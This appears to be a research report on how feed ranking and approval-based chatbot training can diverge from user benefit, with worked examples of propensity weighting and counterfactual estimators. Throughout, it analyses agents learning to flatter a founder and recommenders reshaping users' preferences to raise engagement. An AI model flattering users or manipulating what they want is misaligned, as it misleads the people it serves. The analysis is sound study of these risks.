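|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | | +0.24 |
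| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | | -0.17 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | -0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranking's tweets overall, but they wanted the political tweets it picked less than those they would have seen in chronological order. Their choice of accounts doesn't explain this, because the chronological feed came from accounts they had chosen to follow.

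The study covered one short period, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. A newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It surveyed 715 X users about 19 personal values, from humility to hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with.

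### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and -1 if the participant didn't want to see more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20.

A feed ranked by users' stated preferences was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one, and people felt happier reading it. But partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, so it challenged readers less. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed.

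This is a closer parallel to sycophancy than anything in the engagement-ranked feed, because the participants deliberately said that they wanted, among other things, to see less disagreement. Stanford University reports that Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher on the study of values, warns about the same risk, saying that feeds should not "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with".

The result could partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents, but engagement ranking had picked about half of the 20, so there may have been few civil ones. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents and no longer showed people more of their own side. Stated preferences also don't always favour people's own group. Milli and colleagues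 cite research by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to others of their own race or religion, and ranking by engagement increased it.

### Impulses and considered preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why people might keep engaging with things they don't want by modelling a user with two sets of preferences. One is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. The other is considered and takes account of the whole visit, and the researchers treat it as what the user really wants.

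After each item, the considered self still wants another with probability *q*. Each item also has a probability *p* of triggering an impulse to continue, in which case the user goes on to the next item whether or not the considered self wants it. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". Let *v* be the average value of an item that the considered self wants, and *W* the value of spending that time elsewhere. The expected length of a visit is

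1/(1 - *q*) + *p*/(1 - *p*),

and the expected net benefit is

(*v* - *W*)/(1 - *q*) - *pW*/(1 - *p*).

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the extra items consumed on impulse. If the net benefit would be negative, the user doesn't visit. The table gives an example with *v* = 1.4 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net benefit |
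|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform's users start viewing six items per visit instead of five, the platform can't tell whether it has made them better or worse off. If it keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, engagement rises until users suddenly quit.

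Moreish content isn't always bad. If raising *p* also makes items more enjoyable, so that *v* rises by 0.8 × *p*, the net benefit climbs from 2 to 3 at *p* = 0.5. It then falls to zero at about *p* = 0.84, while visits grow from five items to about ten. Kleinberg and colleagues compare content to party food, where a host can safely keep refilling the salad bowl, but guests who finish the crisps may hope the host won't bring more.

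The platform in this model earns nothing from engagement and aims only to make its users happy. It fails because it assumes that people's behaviour reveals what they want. A chatbot developer with good intentions could make the same mistake by assuming that a founder who replies warmly has received good advice.

When applied to flattery, however, the model is too optimistic in assuming that users know how much they get out of a typical visit, and so leave when it stops being worthwhile. A founder who believes a flattering review is accurate will overestimate the agent's value, and may keep coming back however bad the advice is.

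### Learning only from what the system shows

A recommender's choices also determine what data it gets next. If 10% of people would like a new video and the system shows it to five people chosen at random, there is a 59% chance that none of them likes it. If the system then stops showing the video, it will never get the data needed to correct the mistake. This can happen even if every like is a perfect measure of benefit.

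*Paper Skygest* (2026) analysed 161,669 likes and 41,138 reposts on the feed of the same name, which shows academic papers on the social network Bluesky. It found that how often people reacted to a post depended strongly on how high the post appeared. Some of this difference may be because better posts ranked higher, but a system that counts likes without allowing for position will tend to confirm its own earlier rankings. Recommender researchers have further developed inverse propensity weighting to correct for such differences in exposure.

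An algorithm can also have a lasting effect on the choices people make for themselves. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active X users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* attributes this to people continuing to follow accounts they had found through the algorithm, so that its influence carried over into their chronological feeds.

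This also complicates the study of Twitter feeds. The algorithm had probably influenced which accounts participants followed, and therefore what appeared in their chronological feeds, so the comparison may understate the algorithm's total effect.

An agent that learns from approval has a similar problem with missing data, because it usually sends one response to each request and so gets no data on how the founder would have reacted to a different review. Its saved notes can also outlast the process that produced them, as the followed accounts did. If a developer stopped training an agent on approval but left its memory unchanged, earlier flattery could still affect its answers.

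### When changing users pays

A recommender can raise engagement by finding what people like, or by making them like things that are easier to provide. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the second possibility in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose preferences gradually moved towards the content they expected to see. Users with particular preferences made more predictable choices, which made them easier to engage.

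The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a whole series of recommendations. They scored the items users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

| Preferences used for scoring | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term engagement with penalty |
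|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | -0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | -1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, and worst by the other two standards. It had moved users' preferences into a narrow range that made users easy to engage. The recommender trained on immediate engagement also shifted preferences, but less.

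The last column shows a recommender that the researchers penalised for choosing items that users would not have wanted under their original preferences or after random recommendations. It got somewhat less engagement but did far better by both of those standards. The penalty requires an estimate of how people's preferences would have developed, which a company can't observe. But the penalty still worked well when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past behaviour. The three scores then added up to 15.52, compared with 16.05 when training used the true simulated users.

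These results show that the incentive can exist, but not how often it affects what real recommenders do. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would raise engagement, and they say that real people's preferences are more complex. Users' original or "natural" preferences are also an imperfect standard, since people often have good reasons to change their minds. The experiment on X found changes in real people's opinions, but it didn't test whether those changes increased engagement.

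Micah Carroll later worked with Williams and colleagues on the experiments in which chatbots learned to target susceptible users. The recommender simulation suggests a risk in OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If a company trained an agent directly on satisfaction over many months, it could score higher by making its users easier to satisfy. For example, the agent might teach a founder to expect reassurance instead of criticism.

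### Field tests of other signals

Platforms can rely less on engagement by asking people about what they have just seen. Meta asks randomly chosen users of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%.

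Meta then used the model's predictions to move videos up or down the ranking in a test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The survey ratings were bound to look favourable because Meta had trained the model to predict them, but the rise in engagement shows that using survey answers to rank videos need not hurt a platform's business.

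A survey question about whether users will return can also serve the company more than the user, since a founder might be very likely to return to an agent that flatters every plan. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people on a large social media platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day returns better than likes, shares or two other survey questions did. Over a 14-day test, using predicted answers in the ranking increased sessions per user by 0.03% and reduced reports of objectionable content by 1.36%. Bakhshi and colleagues say these results don't establish any longer-term value to users.

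*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested ranking signals that did not depend on what each user liked. The researchers used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts, reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.

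Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is a small change, but the gap had grown by an average of 0.6 points a year in recent decades. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their well-being and knowledge of the news did not measurably change.

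Meta's use of surveys made users happier with the videos they were shown, while feeds designed to reduce hostility made people slightly less happy with the platforms. Naveed and Fain found something similar to the second result in their experiment, where people were less satisfied with an assistant that put accuracy first. A developer who judges such a change only by users' satisfaction might reject it even if it does some good.

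### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Training on engagement and training on approval can have opposite effects. If someone replies angrily to a post, a feed may count the reply as engagement and show more posts like that one. An approval classifier would usually label an angry reply to a chatbot -1, and training would then discourage the response that caused it. Training on approval should therefore produce less outrage than training on engagement, but it doesn't protect against flattery in the same way. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations is more like a social media feed, because arguments can prolong a conversation as well as compliments can. So the finding that engagement ranking amplifies anger is poor evidence that training on approval makes chatbots flattering. The experiments in which people rated supportive and critical chatbots are much better evidence.

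Chatbots also write their responses, while a recommender can only choose from what other people have posted. A feed can show the founder a glowing review of the meal-delivery plan only if someone has written one. An agent can write one in seconds and base its compliments on what it remembers about the founder, so it has more scope for flattery. But it can also phrase the same criticism more kindly, whereas a recommender can't rewrite a harsh post. Conflicts between approval and benefit may therefore be easier to reduce in chatbots, provided that the kinder version still includes the point that the three-year assumption is unrealistic.

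Some effects of feeds occur only because feeds are social. People who post learn what the algorithm promotes and produce more of it, which changes what everyone else can see. This doesn't happen in a user's private conversations with an agent, because no one else is posting there.

Two lessons from recommender systems apply to chatbots without much further evidence, because they follow from how the data are produced. First, positive reactions can increase for good or bad reasons, and we may not be able to tell which from the reactions alone. Second, an agent learns little about responses it rarely gives. How much harm either problem does in a particular product is still unknown.

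Other lessons need to be tested directly on chatbots. For example, people who welcome flattery in the moment might not endorse it after some thought. A company could survey a random sample of users a day after a conversation, as Meta does immediately after a video, and compare their answers with the labels inferred from their replies. The survey could ask about the agent's behaviour over several weeks as well as about single responses. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged their feeds as a whole, for example by the balance of perspectives, as well as post by post. A founder might likewise enjoy each encouraging review from an agent but still want it to object sometimes.

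Another question is whether chatbots that learn from approval change what their users want. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this, because its affirming chatbot did not learn from people's reactions. In a longer trial, researchers could compare an agent that learns from approval with one that doesn't, and ask users at the start and several months later how much criticism they want. If only the users of the learning agent came to want less criticism, that would be evidence of the effect that Carroll and colleagues simulated.

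## Correcting for missing feedback with propensity weights and counterfactual estimators

When the agent gives the founder of the meal-delivery business a flattering review, the log can't contain the founder's reaction to a candid one, and it may not contain a reaction to the flattering one either. These two gaps need separate corrections because the agent's policy determines which review the founder sees, and the founder decides whether to react.

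Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) can correct for both by dividing each label by its probability of being logged, so a label with a 20% chance counts five times.

### Users who don't react

In the business-plan example, a candid review pleases 50% of founders and a flattering one pleases 70%. Suppose 1,000 founders receive each review, and 20% of pleased founders react, compared with 40% of displeased ones. The candid review then gets 100 favourable reactions and 200 unfavourable ones, so only 33.3% of its reactions are favourable. The table also shows the opposite case, in which pleased founders react more often.

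| Chance of reacting | Review | Pleased reactions | Displeased reactions | Observed approval | Approval after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% if pleased, 40% if displeased | Candid | 100 | 200 | 33.3% | 50% |
| | Flattering | 140 | 120 | 53.8% | 70% |
| 30% if pleased, 10% if displeased | Candid | 150 | 50 | 75% | 50% |
| | Flattering | 210 | 30 | 87.5% | 70% |

The last column uses the estimator

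estimated approval = (1/*n*) × Σ *R*ᵢ*A*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of founders who received the review. *A*ᵢ is 1 if founder *i* was pleased and 0 if not, *R*ᵢ is 1 if that founder reacted and 0 if not, and *e*ᵢ is the founder's probability of reacting. Since *R*ᵢ averages *e*ᵢ, each founder contributes *e*ᵢ*A*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ on average, which is just *A*ᵢ. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. For the candid review in the first row, 100 pleased reactions divided by 0.2 gives 500 pleased founders out of 1,000.

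Weighting narrows flattery's apparent lead from 20.5 percentage points to 20 in the first case and widens it from 12.5 to 20 in the second. In both cases the reaction rate depends only on whether founders are pleased, so it multiplies the odds of approval by the same factor for both reviews, and weighting can't change which review is ahead. The distortion can be much larger if criticism provokes people to react. If founders displeased by a candid review react 40% of the time and everyone else 20%, observed approval is 33.3% for the candid review and 70% for the flattering one, and weighting cuts the lead from 37 points to 20.

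*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied this estimator to film ratings, which are a biased sample because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. One experiment compared two sets of predicted ratings. The first wrongly gave five stars to some films whose true rating was one, and the second did the same to some films whose true rating was four. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Measured only on the ratings users had supplied, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. IPW recovered the true values almost exactly.

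### Responses the agent didn't send

A counterfactual estimator uses logs from one policy to estimate how another would have scored. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) assume that a system logs each request *x*, its response *y*, the feedback *r*, and the probability *π*₀(*y* given *x*) with which it chose that response. The estimated score of a new policy *π* is then

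(1/*n*) × Σ *r*ᵢ × *π*(*y*ᵢ given *x*ᵢ)/*π*₀(*y*ᵢ given *x*ᵢ).

The old policy produces a response with probability *π*₀ and the new policy produces it with probability *π*, so weighting the response by *π*/*π*₀ makes it count as often as it would under the new policy.

For example, suppose an agent has sent 300 flattering reviews and 700 candid ones, and its developer wants to know what share of founders would be pleased by a version that flatters 54% of them. The developer gives each flattering review a weight of 0.54/0.30, or 1.8, and each candid one a weight of 0.46/0.70, or about 0.66. The log contains 210 founders pleased by flattery and 350 pleased by candour. Their weighted total is 608 out of 1,000, so the new version would please about 61% of founders. The developer can calculate this without releasing the new version.

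Search engine clicks have both kinds of missing data. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) assume that people click on a result if they look at it and find it relevant. People are less likely to look at results far down the page, so clicks there get a larger weight. To estimate the chance of looking at each position, the researchers swapped the top result with a randomly chosen lower one on a live search engine for scientific articles. If a result gets 100 clicks in first place and 12 in twenty-first, people are about 12% as likely to look at the lower position. Training on the weighted clicks improved the search engine's results.

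A developer can combine the corrections by multiplying the two weights. If a flattering review has a weight of 1.8 and the founder had a 20% chance of reacting, the label counts nine times (1.8/0.2). Both weights depend on the same three assumptions, which are much easier to satisfy for the agent's choice than for the user's.

| Assumption | Which response the agent sent | Whether the user reacted |
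|---|---|---|
| The propensity is known or can be estimated | The software can log it | The developer has to infer it from behaviour |
| Overlap: every relevant case had some chance of entering the log | Fails if the agent never sends candid reviews | Fails for users who never react |
| No unmeasured confounding: nothing unrecorded affects both the chance of entering the log and the label | Holds if the logged probability reflects everything the agent saw | Fails if hidden displeasure affects who reacts |

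Swaminathan and Joachims note that if the old policy never tries some responses, learning can go wrong even with an unlimited log. This lack of overlap is a problem for an agent that always sends its most likely response, and for one that approval training has made almost always flattering. If 96% of an agent's reviews are flattering, each candid review would need a weight of 25 to estimate what an entirely candid agent would achieve.

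### Why the chance of reacting is hard to estimate

A developer might try to estimate the founders' reaction rates from features in the log, such as the type of review. In the first case above, 300 of the 1,000 founders who received a candid review reacted, which suggests a propensity of 30%. Dividing the 100 pleased reactions by 0.3 gives 333 pleased founders, so the corrected estimate is 33.3%, the same as the uncorrected one. The correction fails because displeasure made founders more likely to react, and the log doesn't show which of the silent founders were displeased.

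Without further assumptions, the 700 silent recipients of the candid review could all have been displeased or all pleased, so its approval rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. For the flattering review, the range is 14% to 88%. Longer logs would not narrow these ranges.

If the developer assumes that pleased founders react at one rate and displeased founders at another, whichever review they received, the four counts in the log determine the two reaction rates and the two approval rates. Solving the equations gives the correct approval rates of 50% and 70%. But if criticism provokes more replies, as in the case where only founders displeased by a candid review react 40% of the time, the same equations give 64% and 89%. The developer could not tell from the log that these figures are wrong.

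Schnabel and colleagues describe a safer way, which requires a small random sample of people whose opinions are known whether or not they would normally have given them. It uses the formula

P(reacts if pleased) = P(pleased among those who react) × P(reacts) / P(pleased).

If a survey finds that candid reviews please 50% of founders, the reaction rate for pleased founders is 1/3 × 0.3 / 0.5, or 20%. The researchers tried this on a Yahoo music dataset in which 5,400 users each rated ten randomly chosen songs. They used 5% of those ratings to estimate the propensities and tested the predictions on the rest. Weighting reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 1.891 to 0.989.

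The survey has to get answers from people who would otherwise have stayed silent. If annoyed founders ignore it too, the developer still lacks their feedback.

Rough propensities can be better than none. Schnabel and colleagues found that weighting with poorly estimated propensities never did worse than no weighting in their tests, though those estimates accounted for how the rating itself affected whether people gave it. Joachims and colleagues found that underestimating small propensities could do harm, while overestimating them was tolerable. This is because underestimating a propensity inflates the reaction's weight. If a founder's true chance of reacting is 10% and the developer estimates 5%, the reaction counts twice as much as it should. If the developer estimates 15%, it counts two-thirds as much as it should.

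### Differences between users

Users also differ in ways that affect both what an agent tells them and whether they like it. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, identify this user-specific confounding and real differences in what people prefer as obstacles to learning preferences from observational data.

Suppose half of all founders are easygoing and half are sceptical. A review pleases 80% of the easygoing founders and 40% of the sceptical ones, whether or not it flatters them. But easygoing founders write friendlier requests, and the agent flatters 60% of them, compared with 20% of the sceptical ones.

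| Founders | Flattering reviews sent | Pleased by flattery | Candid reviews sent | Pleased by candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easygoing | 300 | 240 | 200 | 160 |
| 500 sceptical | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| All | 400 | 280 (70%) | 600 | 320 (53%) |

Flattering reviews appear to be 17 points more popular than candid ones. Weighting every flattering review by the overall frequency of flattery, 40%, leaves the approval rate for flattery at 70%. Using the rate at which each group received flattery instead gives an estimate of 240/0.6 + 40/0.2, or 600 pleased founders out of 1,000. The same calculation for candid reviews also gives 600, so the estimated difference is zero.

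This works even if the agent doesn't know which founders are easygoing, as long as its software logs the probability of each review given the whole prompt, including the founder's wording and any notes from memory. A developer with only old conversations that lack these probabilities would have to guess which differences between users mattered. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions to overcome the limits of observational data. Here, that could mean choosing at random which founders receive a candid review.

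### Long responses and extreme weights

Even with logged probabilities, the weights can become very large, because a language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token, and small differences between policies multiply. If a new policy gives every token in a 200-token review a 5% higher probability than the old policy did, for example 0.525 instead of 0.5, the review's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. In a log of 10,000 reviews, one pleased founder whose review had that weight would raise the estimated approval rate to more than 170%.

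In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less, so much of the difference cancels out. If the ratios vary independently by about 5% per token, 10,000 logged reviews give about as much information as 6,000 unweighted ones. If they vary by about 20%, the same log gives about as much information as three. Both figures assume that the ratios are log-normally distributed. IPW can therefore work for a slightly retrained agent but become useless for a heavily retrained one.

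Missing reactions can also produce large weights. About 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. If half of the messages pleased their users, each heart would represent about 500 such messages.

The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces any weight above a limit with the limit. A limit of 10 would reduce the weight of 17,000 to 10. Clipping makes the estimate more stable but biases it against whatever the new policy does much more often than the old one. Joachims and colleagues found that clipping helped with small datasets, where unclipped weights could be worse than using no weights.

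Weighting broad types of review instead of exact texts also avoids extreme weights, as in the example with weights of 1.8 and 0.66, but it requires treating all flattering reviews as interchangeable. Researchers who study ranked lists often simplify similarly by assuming that people's reaction to one item doesn't depend on the others. That would be a poor assumption for the sentences of a review, since one blunt remark can change how the founder takes the rest.

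#### Self-normalised estimators

A self-normalised estimator divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cases:

Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = *π*(*y*ᵢ given *x*ᵢ)/*π*₀(*y*ᵢ given *x*ᵢ).

Suppose an agent with a 30% chance of flattering each founder flatters 330 out of 1,000, and 231 of those approve. To estimate the approval rate of an agent that always flatters, ordinary IPW weights each flattering review by 1/0.3 and divides the weighted approvals by 1,000, which gives 77%. The self-normalised estimator divides 231 by 330, which gives 70%. It can't produce an approval rate above 100%, but it has a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

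This matters even more when the estimate guides training, because a model can raise its IPW score without finding better responses. In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims give an example in which every request is different, the right response earns 2 and any other response earns 1. If the old policy chose at random among 100 possible responses, a model that merely repeats the logged responses can get an estimated score of 100 or more. Its self-normalised score can't exceed 2, the most any response can earn.

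When the labels are negative, the model can raise its IPW score by avoiding the logged responses, no matter what it says instead. This could easily happen to an agent trained on users' replies, because complaints outnumber praise in chat logs.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that subtracting a well-chosen constant *β* can do better still. Their estimator is

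*β* + (1/*n*) × Σ *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ - *β*).

They prove that with the best *β*, this is at least as accurate as self-normalisation for large logs. For the agent that would flatter 54% of founders, a log of 1,000 reviews gives a standard error of 2.15 percentage points with ordinary IPW, 1.71 with self-normalisation and 1.67 with the best *β*. Self-normalisation gets most of the improvement in this example, but the gap between it and the best *β* can be larger when the policies differ more.

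#### Doubly robust estimators

Doubly robust estimators add a model that predicts approval. For missing reactions, the formula is

(1/*n*) × Σ [*m*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ - *m*ᵢ)/*e*ᵢ],

where *m*ᵢ is the predicted probability that founder *i* was pleased. The prediction covers everyone, and the weighted reactions correct its errors. There is an equivalent formula for responses the agent didn't send. It predicts how users would react to the new policy's responses and uses the log to correct the predictions. Good predictions leave less for the weights to correct, so the estimate varies less.

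Normally, the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are correct. In the first business-plan case, suppose the model wrongly predicts 40% approval for candid reviews but the propensities are correct. The estimate is then 400 + 100 × 0.6/0.2 - 200 × 0.4/0.4 = 500 pleased founders out of 1,000, which is still the right answer.

In this case, a correct prediction doesn't make up for wrong propensities. With a correct prediction of 50% but a propensity of 30% for everyone, the estimate is 500 + 100 × 0.5/0.3 - 200 × 0.5/0.3, or 333. A correct prediction is enough only if, among founders who look alike in the log, those who react are as pleased as those who don't. Doubly robust estimators are useful for estimating how a new policy would do when the propensities are known, but they don't correct for hidden displeasure.

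### ImplicitRM

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to reward models for chatbots. Its method, ImplicitRM, is designed for behaviour such as copying a response, which can indicate approval but has no clear negative counterpart. Someone who doesn't copy a response may have disliked it, or may have been satisfied just reading it.

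The method assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and are also inclined to act. This puts every response into one of four groups:

| Group | User likes the response | User is inclined to act | User copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

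Only the positive and active group is visible in the log. Two small networks on top of the same frozen language model estimate the probability *a* that the user likes a response and the probability *t* that the user is inclined to act. If *a* is 0.7 and *t* is 0.2, the user copies the response with probability 0.14. Of the remaining 0.86, the negative and active group accounts for 0.06, the positive and passive group for 0.56, and the negative and passive group for 0.24. If the user doesn't copy the response, there is therefore a 65% chance (0.56/0.86) that they liked it.

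Training uses this probability, *p*, as a partial label. It sets *p* to 1 for copied responses and minimises the average of

-[*p* × log *a* + (1 - *p*) × log(1 - *a*)].

A matching loss trains the network that estimates *t*. After each step, the system recalculates the four groups from the updated networks.

#### Tests with simulated copying

Wang and colleagues simulated the feedback using three datasets that already contained ratings. They treated responses rated above the median as liked by users, hid some of these positive labels, and treated every response without a visible positive label as unlabelled. They then checked how well each reward model predicted the original ratings. The table gives R-squared, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating.

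| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (no copy means dislike) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPW | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best other method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

IPW did worse than the naive method on HelpSteer because it, too, treated responses without positive feedback as disliked, and weighting can't correct wrong labels. Developers whose only feedback is copies or hearts risk the same problem, but the result is less relevant to agents that also record complaints.

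Both parts of ImplicitRM seemed to matter. On HelpSteer, R-squared fell to 0.244 when the researchers ruled out the positive and passive group, and to 0.219 when they stopped the second network from learning. They also used the reward models to train chatbots on safety. On the HarmBench test, a judge model considered 84% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses safe after training with the naive reward model, and 93% after training with ImplicitRM.

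As the researchers describe it, the simulation was easier than a real log because every liked response had the same chance of a visible label, whatever its subject. ImplicitRM is meant to correct for differences in how readily responses prompt an action, such as people copying factual answers more often than casual conversation. But in the simulation, every liked response initially led to an action, and the researchers then hid some of these at random. Disliked responses had a 50% chance of an action, but this had no effect because they never produced visible feedback. The tests show that ImplicitRM can recover hidden positive labels, but they are weak evidence that it corrects for uneven reaction rates.

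#### Whether preference and reaction can be separated

The log shows only how often users copy a response, which is the product of *a* and *t*. A copying rate of 14% could equally mean that 70% of users like a response and 20% of those copy it, or that 35% like it and 40% of those copy it.

ImplicitRM's training doesn't favour either one. If it starts from 70% approval and a 20% chance of acting, the copied responses contribute 0.14 to the average label and the others contribute 0.56, so the approval estimate stays at 70%. If it starts from 35% and 40%, they contribute 0.14 and 0.21, and the estimate stays at 35%. The equations also remain the same if the two networks swap roles, so they don't determine which network represents liking and which represents acting.

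Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, but getting those probabilities right is the hard part. Their proof also assumes that, for a given prompt and response, whether a user likes the response doesn't affect whether they are inclined to act. A developer could test the estimates by asking a random sample of users whether they liked a response. Showing a copy button to randomly chosen users would also help, because it would affect whether they copy a response but not whether they like it.

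For the founder's two reviews, the method could get the comparison right if people copied liked reviews at the same rate. If they copied 20% of those they liked, they would copy 10% of candid reviews and 14% of flattering ones. But founders might copy 40% of the candid reviews they liked, because those contain corrections to work through, and then the candid review would have the higher copying rate, 20% to 14%. ImplicitRM would have to work out from the text alone that this reflects usefulness for editing rather than greater approval. (A developer who cares about benefit might prefer it to fail.)

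#### What a copy means

ImplicitRM also assumes that anyone who copies a response likes it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work could allow for mistakes such as misclicks. But people can also copy a response deliberately to complain about it, and ImplicitRM would treat that response as certainly liked.

Even when a copy does show approval, "true preference" in the paper means the ratings in the original dataset. For PKU-SafeRLHF, those ratings measured the severity of harm, so the simulated users approved of safe responses by design. Real users don't always approve of safe responses. Liu and colleagues found that people often praised a chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request. A reward model that recovered those users' preferences perfectly might make a chatbot less safe.

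### CausalRM

*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, addresses a related problem with feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes. According to the abstract, some of this feedback misrepresents what the user thought, and users give more feedback on responses they feel strongly about. The method uses a modified loss to correct for the mistaken labels and propensity weights to correct for the uneven feedback. The paper reports improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, both safety tests.

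Strong feelings may prompt founders to reply. This would make the propensity harder to estimate, because the developer can't see how strongly a silent founder felt. A model could learn which kinds of text tend to provoke people, but two founders can feel differently about the same review.

A different method, also called CausalRM, does address sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents this method, which aims to stop reward models from scoring answers higher merely because they are long or agree with the user, and reports that it reduced both biases. The method changes what the reward model learns from a response but doesn't correct for missing feedback.

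### Why correct weights recover approval but not benefit

IPW estimates the average of whatever label the developer puts into it. Swaminathan and Joachims say their method aims to maximise "expected user satisfaction", and Schnabel and colleagues estimate how much people would have enjoyed the recommended films. If the label is approval, IPW estimates average approval, even with perfect propensities and unlimited data.

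No other choice of weights would change this. Suppose two groups of founders receive the same reviews, feel equally pleased and react in the same way, but the flattering review benefits 30% of founders in one group and 90% in the other. Both groups produce the same log, so any formula that uses only the log must give the same result for both. The correct weights give 70% for both, which is their approval rate but not the rate of benefit in either group. The developer therefore needs some data on benefit to estimate it.

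Joachims and colleagues prove that even many mistaken clicks don't change which ranking comes out best, as long as users click on relevant results more often than irrelevant ones and the error rates are the same for all results. Founders' approval of the reviews doesn't meet these conditions, so we can't assume that its errors as a measure of benefit average out. If the error rates were the same for candid and flattering reviews, the example's figures would imply that founders are pleased 42% of the time when a review benefits them and 82% of the time when it doesn't.

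Accurate correction can therefore increase sycophancy. Suppose pleased founders react 30% of the time and displeased ones 10%, and the developer trains an agent that initially flatters 30% of founders. With *β* = 10 in the formula for the optimised policy, training on the uncorrected approval rates raises flattery to 60%, and 50% of founders benefit from their reviews. Training on the corrected rates raises flattery to 76%, and only 42% benefit. If criticism instead provokes extra replies, as in the earlier case, correction reduces flattery after training from 94% to 76%.

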